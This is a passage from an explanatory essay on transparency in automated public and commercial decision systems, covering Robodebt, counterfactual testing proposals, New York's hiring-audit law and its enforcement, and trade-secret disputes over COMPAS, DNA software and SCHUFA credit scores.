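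Suppose somebody earns 1,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while claiming. Her annual income is 13,000 dollars, which the scheme treats as 500 dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If her benefit would fall by 50 cents for each dollar above 100, the calculation is:

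False debt = 13 fortnights × 0.5 × (500 − 100) = 2,600 dollars

Anyone can understand the averaging rule and see why it fails for people with irregular work. Catherine Holmes, who led the official inquiry, called averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface to its report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Yet the government wrongly recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), or almost 2,000 dollars each on average. Several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

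Before the scheme began, officials knew of legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful. According to the Law Society Journal, the Department of Social Services told the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, in early 2015 that the scheme might need new legislation. But the proposal that went to cabinet didn't reveal how the scheme would use averaging.

Affected people also exposed the fault. From 2016, some challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn government decisions. The tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging, and in March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* quotes a minister as saying that the inquiry counted at least 424 tribunal cases about averaging.

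These people could understand the rule, had facts that proved it wrong and won at the tribunal, but the government kept using the same calculation on everybody else. The Canberra Times reports that the Department of Human Services neither appealed against Carney's decisions nor followed them. An appeal would have moved the cases to a higher level of the tribunal, where the rulings would have become public. By not appealing, the department kept other recipients from learning about its defeats.

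Some officials hadn't read the decisions. The New Daily reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry its 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That would have been about 33 decisions per person. The branch had other work, but it needed only one person to notice that the tribunal kept rejecting the same calculation.

A Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato finally stopped the scheme. In late 2019 the government accepted that it could not lawfully establish her debt by averaging alone. According to BTW Media, the court made its orders with the government's consent, without a full trial on the scheme. The government soon stopped relying on averaging, and in 2020 it agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement.

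Unlike the tribunal's rulings, Amato's case was public, and the government could not treat it as affecting only one person. But it came more than two years after Carney's first decision, and the full inquiry did not report until July 2023. Several of the inquiry's 57 recommendations were meant to make sure that officials could not ignore tribunal rulings again.

Robodebt shows a weakness in the five-step argument for explanations. The tribunal could cancel an individual debt, so a claimant had a remedy and all five conditions could hold for her. But cancelling her debt didn't change the rule that had created it. A better explanation would have helped more people appeal, and perhaps win, but the department could have kept using the rule while losing individual appeals.

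### Letting people test a system themselves

The Houston ruling entitled teachers to check their scores but didn't specify a method. Stewart proposes a general procedure that wouldn't require a lawsuit. Anyone who receives an unfavourable decision in which an algorithm played a material part could ask, within 30 days, to submit altered versions of her details and see how the result changes. She could make up to 50 queries. For each one she would see the score, its margin of error and how it ranks against other people's, but not the model. The organisation would have to run the queries on the version of the model used in the decision. If it hadn't kept that version, the person hearing the appeal would presume in her favour.

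This resembles the limited queries that Huang and Grote recommend, but Stewart also specifies which results would justify an appeal:

- The change turns a refusal into an approval, or the reverse.
- It moves the person by more than 15 percentile points, for example from above 50% of applicants to above 66%.
- She is within ten percentile points of the threshold, and the change moves her by more than five.
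- At least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

Stewart invents a 58-year-old engineer, Maria, who applies for a job. The employer's software rejects her because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would have to justify the difference. If it couldn't, she would win her appeal without needing to know how the software worked or why age affected it.

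Maria's score also rises to 0.69 when she replaces two older programming technologies on her CV with two newer ones. This change is less revealing, because the employer may simply want people who know the newer ones. Stewart leaves it to the person hearing the appeal to decide whether a change should have made a difference.

The proposed thresholds might also lead to too many appeals. Stewart estimates that about 8% of altered inputs would move a person by more than 20 percentile points, but doesn't describe the data behind the estimate. At that rate, someone who tried 15 unrelated changes would have about a 71% chance of finding at least one that moved them that far (1 − 0.92¹⁵). The proposed threshold is only 15 points, so the chance of reaching it would be higher. Most people who tested a system thoroughly could therefore appeal, whether or not the decision was wrong. An organisation could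 reduce this problem by asking people to say in advance which change they think matters.

The main objection is that people would use the answers to cheat. Stewart replies that 50 queries reveal very little about a complex model, and that American housing campaigners have tested for discrimination since 1968 without causing such problems. They send pairs of applicants who differ only in, say, race, and compare how landlords treat them. The first reply doesn't apply to simple formulas like the invented lender's, which took only three queries to work out. But the harm depends on what people can do with the information. An applicant who learns that a missed payment lowers their score by 60 points can pay on time, while a fraudster who learns which answer triggers a check can avoid it by giving a different one.

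For fraud detection, Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives run the tests, and only after a delay. This approach could work for DWP's model for benefit advances, but DWP would first have to tell claimants that the model had flagged them.

An organisation could also cheat by programming its system to discriminate except during tests, much as some carmakers rigged their cars to pass emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for treating test queries differently.

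In Houston, testing would have been hard to arrange because every teacher's score depended on everyone else's results. In Idaho, people could have seen how each answer affected their budget, but not that the state had built the formula from faulty records. Both groups needed the underlying data as well.

Stewart's thresholds don't cover the fault in Robodebt. If the woman with the false debt had earned the same total in the other half of the year, or evenly over all 26 fortnights, the scheme would have calculated the same average, because it used only her annual income. The fault was that the result stayed the same when the timing of her earnings changed, whereas all of Stewart's grounds for appeal require the result to change.

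## Have disclosure rules made these systems more open?

People can't test or challenge a system they don't know exists. The Dutch government didn't tell people when SyRI had flagged them, and DWP doesn't tell claimants when its model has flagged their request. Some governments therefore make organisations publish information about whole systems, whether or not anyone has complained.

| Instrument | Example | What the public can learn | Who provides it |
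|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the Dutch Algorithm Register | What a system is for, what data it uses and what staff do with its output | The public body that uses it |
| Impact assessment | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | How much harm the system could do and what safeguards it has | The department that plans to use it |
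| Bias audit | New York City's Local Law 144 | How often a hiring tool selects people of each sex and race | An auditor hired by the employer |

In Canada, a federal department answers a questionnaire that assigns its system one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as having a human make the final decision. The department publishes the results, but they are largely a forecast of the system's effects. Only a bias audit has to report how the system treats different groups, and its results may not describe real applicants.

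### What British departments publish

DWP's record of its model for benefit advances is in the British register, which opened in November 2021. The register had 59 records by May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The government had added 53 of them in the previous 12 months, so only six came from the first two and a half years. It made the records compulsory for central departments in 2024, which probably explains most of the increase.

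The number of records has since more than doubled. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, counted 125 in 2026, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* later counted 136 from 73 public bodies.

The 136 records could cover nearly all the relevant tools in use or only a small part of them. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that departments met a target to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every relevant tool they had identified as of March that year. But the departments identified the tools themselves, so a department that overlooked a tool could meet the target without publishing anything about it. The target also left out the public bodies attached to the departments.

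Published records can also have large gaps. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets these bodies withhold information that could endanger safety, hinder law enforcement, damage commercial interests or help people game a process. Some of the secrecy in DWP's record may be justified for a fraud model, but outsiders can't judge this without seeing what DWP withheld.

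*Designing transparency for government AI* argues that sharing information early could have reduced some of the harm in scandals such as the A-level grades and Robodebt. This is plausible for Robodebt, because the flaw in averaging incomes was easy to see. But officials kept doing it even after losing at the tribunal, so a register entry would have helped only if it had created pressure they couldn't ignore.

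In March 2026 the British government evaluated how far the records increase public understanding of its algorithms and trust in them, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. Understanding is a sensible measure of success, but trust is a poor one because a record that reveals a serious fault should reduce it.

Other governments have also had trouble relying on organisations to describe their own systems. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, a team led by the University of Sydney found that many agencies' statements were hard to find or contained little meaningful information (ADM+S Centre, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

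New York City also publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. The March 2026 edition listed a record number of tools. But the city relies on agencies to report their own, according to a state audit described in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). In November 2025 the council passed a package of laws that could reduce this reliance. The laws create an oversight office and a public directory of every city AI system that has been reviewed, according to New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025).

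### Hiring audits in New York

Local Law 144 applies mainly to private employers. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants in New York City, or employees for promotion, has had to commission an independent audit every year, post a summary on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

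Suppose a tool advances 60 of 120 men and 36 of 90 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

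*Null Compliance* (2024) reports how employers initially responded. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites for audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each employer.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
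| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures are low given how common automated screening is. In a 2022 survey by a trade group for human resources executives, 64% of companies said they used AI or other automation to review or screen applications, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), though that figure includes tools that Local Law 144 doesn't cover.

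The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers the way it uses a tool. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

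The researchers call the result "null compliance". An employer that has posted nothing may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its recruiters have enough say that the law doesn't apply. An outsider can't tell which. The 5% is therefore only the share of employers that posted audits, and nobody can work out a rate of lawbreaking from it without knowing how many should have posted them.

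For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing audit reports. By November 2024 they had 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although not all such software ranks or rejects people. Employers also seem to have been slow to repeat their audits. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

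Few job seekers are likely to use these documents. The Cornell students often gave up after clicking through 17 pages in search of a notice, or 19 in search of an audit. None of the audits they found had enough information to help someone decide whether to apply. Researchers have been the most visible users of the documents, and the city later used the researchers' lists for its own checks.

### How the city enforced the law

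Employers can face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but only if someone finds the violation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that found the first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had mostly waited for complaints. It received only two, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

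Two complaints in two years are weak evidence that few applicants had a problem, because many applicants don't know that a tool screened them, and those who do complain may not get through. When the auditors tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to send the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, in areas such as the quality of the companies' audits and the independence of whoever conducted them. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 came from lists kept by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union of companies that had published audits. The department was therefore checking only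 employers that had at least tried to comply, and could not have found any that had posted nothing.

The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance given where it had looked. It accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations and part of another, promising to track complaints properly, ask for demonstrations of hiring tools and use the city's technology experts. But it declined to find out why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations nobody has reported, or to investigate all 17 potential problems fully. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account of the main findings matches theirs.

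*Null Compliance* had blamed this passivity on the law, which it said gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law does allow the department to look for violations, but that it rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, the city could improve enforcement considerably without changing the law, though it would still have to deal with employers that decide the law doesn't cover them.

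Enforcement may now be getting stricter. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to lead consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies that the department has more money and staff, a new research division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises them to list the automated hiring tools they use. Its advice is evidence that lawyers expect more investigations, though penalties under Local Law 144 would be better evidence that employers face them. In May 2026 a council member proposed an office within the department that would handle complaints about AI and could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties.

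### How much can a published audit reveal?

Employers may have published mainly their good audit results, since a bad one could help somebody sue them. The Cornell study collected 386 impact ratios from published audits, and only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it.

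Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of their 116 audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier figure because each audit contains many ratios. The 386 ratios in the Cornell study came from 13 reports, and as many as nine of those reports could have contained a ratio below 0.8. An audit that compares more groups is more likely to contain a low ratio, sometimes by chance.

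Missing data can matter more than either figure suggests. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change a group's result by assuming that all the missing people belong to that group:

Lowest possible selection rate = selected ÷ (applicants + missing)

Highest possible selection rate = (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

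In the example above, the tool advanced 36 of 90 women. Suppose it also assessed 30 people who didn't state their sex. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them all, it advanced 36 of 120 women, or 30%. If all 30 were women and it advanced them all, it advanced 66 of 120, or 55%. The men's rate was 50%, so the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.1, although the audit reports 0.8.

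In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Where the audits gave the number of these applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this case is unlikely, because the applicants with missing data would all have to come from one group. When they assigned these applicants to groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

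Some audits may not describe the employer's own hiring, because an auditor can combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This can hide a problem. Suppose two employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants, and the tool advances 50 men at each, but 25 women at the first and 75 at the second. The combined figures are 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women, an impact ratio of 1.0, even though women at the first employer were half as likely as men to advance.

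If there isn't enough real data, the law also allows test data. About 16% of the reports used it. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, so the results can't show how the tool treats real people.

The audit has another weakness when a tool gives scores. It must report the share of each group that scored above the median (the middle score), whatever pass mark the employer uses. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, women have a third of the men's chance of an interview.

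### Has disclosure changed any system?

One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs based in New York City to comply with the law, but still used them elsewhere. Nobody learned whether the tools were biased.

Another employer took down an audit that showed impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The researchers asked whether it had stopped using the tool or only hidden the result, but it didn't reply. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that two of the 25 companies on a public list of audits later removed them. When an employer removes a bad audit, the public can't tell whether it also stopped using the tool.

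Comparing audits from different years doesn't help much either. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a vendor had changed its tool between 2023 and 2024, because the audits lacked details such as a version number. Some later audits reused data from the same period as the earlier ones, and some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't know whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

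Governments have changed systems after measuring their results. DWP promised to retrain its model after its fairness assessment, and Amsterdam dropped a model for screening welfare applications after a pilot found it biased. In both cases, the organisation that found the fault could also correct it. A job seeker who finds a low impact ratio on an employer's website can decide not to apply, but Local Law 144 gives her no right to sue and doesn't require the employer to change anything.

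The British records describe how a system should work, so they are most useful to someone who already suspects a fault and needs to know where to look. A journalist or member of parliament can use them to ask better questions, which an anonymous claimant cannot do. A register could do more if it required public bodies to publish test results and say how they responded to them.

### Would an audit or an explanation find discrimination?

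The invented lender gives ten points for every year at the same address. Suppose it approves 100 of 200 applicants born in the country (50%) and 30 of 100 recent immigrants (30%), so the immigrants' impact ratio is 0.6. An auditor can discover this without seeing the formula. But a faithful explanation to each refused immigrant would list only income, missed payments and years at the address, and so would look neutral despite the unequal results.

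Conversely, an audit can miss discrimination that a counterfactual would reveal. Suppose the formula takes 30 points off every woman's score. Of 100 men, 50 are approved. Of 100 women, 60 would be approved without the penalty, perhaps because they have higher incomes, but only 50 are approved with it. The impact ratio is 1.0, so the audit finds no problem, yet ten women have been denied a loan because of their sex. Any of the ten could discover this from a counterfactual that changed only her sex.

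Maya Krishnan's argument that group figures are enough to uncover discrimination therefore holds for the address rule but not for the penalty on women. Wachter and colleagues conceded that counterfactuals don't provide the statistics needed to test for racial bias. A regulator that used only group figures or only counterfactuals would miss one of these faults.

An unequal result also doesn't show what caused it. The lender might have refused the immigrants because of the address rule, lower incomes or more missed payments. It could test the address rule by removing the points for years at the address and lowering the pass mark so that it still approves 130 people. If it then approved 92 of the people born in the country and 38 of the immigrants, the rates would be 46% and 38%, and the impact ratio would rise to 0.83. The address rule would account for much of the gap, and the lender would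 have to show that the rule predicts repayment well enough to justify keeping it. The audit would have found the problem, but somebody would need access to the model to trace it to a rule.

Audits are also less useful for small groups. Local Law 144 lets an auditor omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a few people can greatly change its selection rate. In the Cornell study, this exemption removed 20% of the impact ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups. The law doesn't require figures on age or disability either, so it would not have helped Maria, the 58-year-old engineer in Stewart's example, who found the problem by changing her graduation year. Testing a single application works no matter how few people share the applicant's characteristics, as long as the organisation allows it.

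Most employers lease their hiring tools from vendors, and usually neither the employer nor its auditor can examine a tool's inner workings or the data behind it. They can calculate an impact ratio from the tool's results, but if the ratio is low, they may have to ask the vendor why, and the vendor may refuse to tell them.

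## Can trade secrets block an explanation?

Vendors that refuse to explain their hiring tools often say the explanation is a trade secret, meaning confidential information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Lenders, credit bureaus and makers of court software use the same defence. One American court accepted such secrecy even though the affected person faced prison.

### A prison sentence and a secret score

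In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the scores as one reason for refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

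Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not reveal how it weighted the information about Loomis to produce his risk scores. Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't check whether the judge had relied on accurate information. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal records used to produce the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence and would have imposed it without the scores.

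The court did bar judges from relying on COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required any report containing the scores to warn that the company keeps its weighting secret. But the warning doesn't help a judge decide how far to discount a score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court got few answers when it asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works.

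Checking the inputs is also less useful than the court suggested. New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, despite his excellent record, after COMPAS rated him a high risk. He found that an official had wrongly answered a question about his conduct in prison. He couldn't show the board how much the mistake mattered, because he didn't know the weight COMPAS gave that answer.

### Wexler's argument

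In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler tells Rodríguez's story and argues that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases. A privilege is a right to withhold evidence that a court could otherwise demand. In 2015, for example, a California appeals court let the developer of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA, withhold its code from a man accused of murder.

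Wexler points out that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from taking a company's information unfairly, and a defendant who wants to test the evidence against him is not a competitor. If the code is sensitive, a judge can issue a protective order that lets the defence examine it but forbids them to pass it on. Companies that sue each other already get access to trade secrets this way, and Wexler sees no reason to give less access to someone who may go to prison. Under a trade secret privilege, the defendant may also have to show why he needs the code before he has seen it.

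One reply is that protective orders can fail, because an expert who studies the code for a defendant may later work for a competitor and can't forget what they learned. A judge can reduce this risk by excluding experts with ties to competitors, though in a small field that may leave few to choose from. Companies might also stop developing tools for courts if they had to disclose the code, but a government can make access a condition of buying the tool.

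TrueAllele's developer has also argued that tests on samples with known answers are a better guide to reliability than the code. Such tests are important, but they can miss faults that arise only in unusual cases. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's forensic laboratory to show its own DNA program to a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, who found that it sometimes dropped data from its calculations without alerting the user. The laboratory stood by its results, but the defence could now ask whether the dropped data mattered in its case. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order.

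Wexler's argument would not by itself have won Loomis's case, which concerned his right to a fair sentence rather than a trade secret privilege. It is also harder to apply to a refused loan, where the applicant's liberty isn't at stake. But her point about competitors applies to both cases, since a borrower who wants to know why a lender refused her isn't trying to compete with it.

### What can a company keep secret?

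The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known or readily accessible to people in the field, has commercial value because it is secret, and is protected by reasonable steps its holder has taken to keep it secret. American federal law has a similar definition. No office examines or registers trade secrets in advance, as patent offices do with inventions, so a court may reject a company's claim that its formula is a trade secret.

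The claim can cover very different parts of a scoring system:

| Part | Why the company guards it | What a refused applicant could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A competitor could run it | Very little without an expert |
| Weights | A competitor could copy the scoring rule | Recalculate her score |
| Training data | They cost money to collect and describe other people | Have an expert test whether the rule is sound |
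| Threshold | Applicants could aim just above it | See how far short she fell |

According to Blasek (2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the credit bureau SCHUFA could protect its scoring formula, the general values used in it, the weights and the way it formed comparison groups as trade secrets. The court placed secrecy above people's interest in transparency because it thought legislators had intended that. The GDPR later replaced the law the court had relied on.

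The most straightforward reason for secrecy is to prevent copying, and the risk of copying depends on what the company sells. A competitor that learned SCHUFA's weights would still lack the records to apply them to. SAS, which rated Houston's teachers, was more exposed because the school district already had the pupils' test results and was paying for the calculation. Even so, explaining one teacher's score would reveal much less than disclosing the code.

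Companies also fear gaming, in which people change their inputs to get a better score without becoming a better risk. This has happened in American credit scoring. A cardholder can add another person to her account, and the account's history then appears in that person's credit file. Some firms paid cardholders with good records to add strangers. Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO score, at first planned to ignore all shared accounts. That would have hurt spouses who shared a card honestly, so the company instead changed the formula to reduce the benefit from these paid arrangements.

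Gaming is a real problem, but secrecy isn't the only way to prevent it. If the invented lender reveals that it gives ten points for each year at an address, an applicant may falsely claim to have lived at theirs for ten years, but the lender can ask for proof. A public body has a better case for hiding what triggers a fraud check, even if that information has no commercial value and so isn't a trade secret.

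### Can people rebuild a model from its explanations?

Even a company that keeps its formula secret may give it away through the explanations it sends out. Suppose the invented lender tells each refused applicant how her inputs compare with the average applicant's, but discloses neither its weights nor the averages. Two refused applicants compare their letters:

| Input | First applicant | Her attribution | Second applicant | Her attribution | Weight |
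|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 30 | −20 | 40 | +20 | 40 ÷ 10 = 4 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −30 | 2 | −90 | −60 ÷ 1 = −60 |
| Years at address | 2 | −40 | 4 | −20 | 20 ÷ 2 = 10 |

The two people can find each weight by dividing the difference between their attributions by the difference between their inputs, which cancels out the averages. They both scored 380, so they can also work out the 300 points that everyone starts with. Two letters would be enough even for a weighted sum with 250 inputs, if the two people differed on every input. If the letters gave only scores, they would need at least 251 letters to find the 250 weights and the starting figure.

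Smitha Milli and colleagues proved in 2019 that someone who can request enough explanations can reconstruct a simple neural network, not just a weighted sum. The explanations they studied show how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. The number of requests needed depends on the size of the network, not on how many inputs it has.

The fear of reconstruction is therefore justified when explanations give exact numbers, especially if the model is simple, but it is a much weaker reason for giving no explanation. The lender could tell the applicant that her missed payment counted most, or that she would have passed without it. Two applicants who compared such letters would learn far less about the formula than they would from exact numbers. Even someone who rebuilt the formula would not have the repayment records behind it.

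### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case on secrecy began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated credit check by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK went to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the decision. The company argued that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her anything more.

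In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The company had told CK little more than that it weighted certain data about her equally. It had also sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand. But Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

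CK sued again. The Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included:

- the data about her that the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula
- the value she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The list might contain other people's data, which was a further problem. The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

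In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision about them. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, and the company can't refuse to give one because its system is complicated.

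The Court also held that a company doesn't necessarily have to disclose its algorithm, and that it can't satisfy the duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. Neither would help most people understand the decision. This weakens the argument for secrecy, because companies often object to disclosing code that the law doesn't require them to disclose. The invented lender's formula is so short that, with a sentence or two about each input, it might count as a sufficient explanation.

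Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret can still make its case, but it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

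The Court didn't adopt the expert's list, and it gave CK only part of what she needed to check the company's explanation. She can verify her own data by asking for a copy, and the company must explain the difference between the good rating it reported to her and the bad one that led to the refusal. But she may not be able to tell whether a clear explanation matches the model. Checking that is mainly up to the authority or court that can see the protected material.

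More than five years passed between the first Austrian court ruling and the Court's judgment. Few people in CK's position would have persisted that long over a two-year contract worth 240 euros.

### Why SCHUFA won and its secrecy defence lost

German courts had already begun to move away from the 2014 ruling. In April 2025 a regional court, LG Bayreuth (2025), held that trade secrecy did not override a person's right to learn how her data affected her score and with what weight. The Federal Court of Justice ruled on the question in four cases against SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the reasoning in the four judgments is almost word for word the same.

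*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a letter that one of the claimants received from SCHUFA in October 2023. A table listed every score SCHUFA had sent to companies about him in the previous year, with ratings for groups of data such as past payment problems and the length of his credit history. For enquiries from the same bank, the probability that he would meet his obligations varied between 2.13% and 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not explain why. The appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to reveal the weights of the criteria that most influenced his score, but not the algorithm itself.

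The Federal Court overturned that order because the Dresden court had not established whether the score had harmed him. Following the 2023 European ruling on SCHUFA, the Federal Court accepted that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. But the right to an explanation arises only if a company relied heavily on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA says it calculated his "base score" only for his own information and never sent it to anyone. If the Dresden court finds this is true, SCHUFA does not have to explain that score. The Federal Court also found parts of the Dresden order too vague, including its reference to the criteria that influence the score "most".

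A refused customer can rarely prove how much a score mattered, because she can't see how the bank made its decision. OLG Nürnberg (2025), another appeal court, had left the burden of proof on her because the credit bureau couldn't see this either. The Federal Court rejected that approach, and she now has to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to the company and that an unfavourable decision followed soon after. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on that presumption. SCHUFA might, for example, produce evidence that the bank refused her because of her income.

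Where the score was decisive, the 2023 letters were inadequate. Pfitzer reports that SCHUFA must explain how it rates each type of data and how it weighs the types against each other. It must also address obvious discrepancies, such as very different scores for the same person. The court rejected the general objection that this would reveal a trade secret. Even a real trade secret is not absolutely protected, and a judge or authority must weigh it against the person's interests, as the European Court had required.

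The claimant has no right under the GDPR to learn how well the score predicts behaviour. In the Federal Court's view, the right of access does not cover evidence of a scoring model's scientific soundness. An applicant could therefore learn that her address counted heavily but not whether addresses help predict repayment, which she would need to know to challenge the use of her address.

Nicolas (2026) points out in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that how much detail SCHUFA must give is still undecided. The court in Dresden will have to settle that, and the claimants may first reword their demands.

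### Must someone be harmed first?

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the easier standard of proof but objects that people must lose a loan or a flat before they can find out how the scoring works. In Hubrig's view, the court has taken a right that should let citizens question a system in advance and reduced it to a way of limiting the damage afterwards.

The timing of an explanation matters. Someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year might want to know now how much an old unpaid bill will count against her. If she learns this only after she is refused, another buyer may have the house. She can still ask for a copy of her data before she applies, and might find a bill that belongs to somebody else, but she can't demand to know how much a bill would count against her.

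The GDPR is partly responsible for this. It guarantees information about the logic of an automated decision "at least" when the decision significantly affects a person. The words "at least" allow legislators or companies to provide more, but they make it hard to argue that a court must order an explanation for everybody.

Germany has since added its own rule, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. The Bundestag adopted it in April 2026, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026), and it took effect on 20 November. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring in Germany and says it sets more specific transparency requirements.

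### What SCHUFA now discloses

By the time of the October judgments, SCHUFA had already launched the new score built from twelve criteria. The old method used about 250 data points, according to PwC Legal. SCHUFA says that individuals and companies now see the same score for the first time. People can also calculate it themselves, as Fiedler (2026) reports in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*. The points for payment problems show how much more specific this is than a rating between "++" and "–":

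| Payment problems on file | Points |
|---|---|
| None | 264 |
| Settled, immediately afterwards | 100 |
| Settled one year ago | 135 |
| Settled two years ago | 152 |
| Still unsettled | SCHUFA calculates no score |

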